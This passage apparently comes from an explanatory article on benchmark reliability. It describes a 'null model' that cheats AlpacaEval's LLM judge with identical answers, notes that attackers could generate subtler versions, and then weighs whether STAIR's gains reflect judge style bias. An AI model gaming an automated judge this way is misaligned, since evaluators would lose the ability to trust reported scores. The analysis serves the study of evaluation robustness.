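Anyone who read the submission would notice the cheat at once, because all 805 answers are identical. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a language model to write less obvious versions, and call for benchmarks to include defences against cheating. Their results show that an attacker can manipulate a benchmark even if it agrees with people on ordinary answers, but they don't show that the rankings of honestly submitted models are wrong.

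### What this means for STAIR

The main evidence that STAIR makes models more helpful also comes from AlpacaEval. Given the null-model result, that evidence is best read as one judge's preference, which can depend on things other than usefulness. Style may have influenced the result, because nearly half of Llama's gain came from the stage that imitated GPT-4o, and AlpacaEval's standard judge is another GPT-4 model, which might favor answers that resemble its own.

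The gain may still be real. The null model needed text built to break the judge's form, and nothing suggests that STAIR's answers contain anything similar. STAIR also trained on its own ratings, not on AlpacaEval's verdicts, so it had no direct way to learn that judge's weaknesses. The school mathematics test GSM8K has known answers, so its scores don't depend on a judge's preferences. Llama's score on it rose slightly, which supports the narrower claim that the safety training did not damage its mathematical ability.
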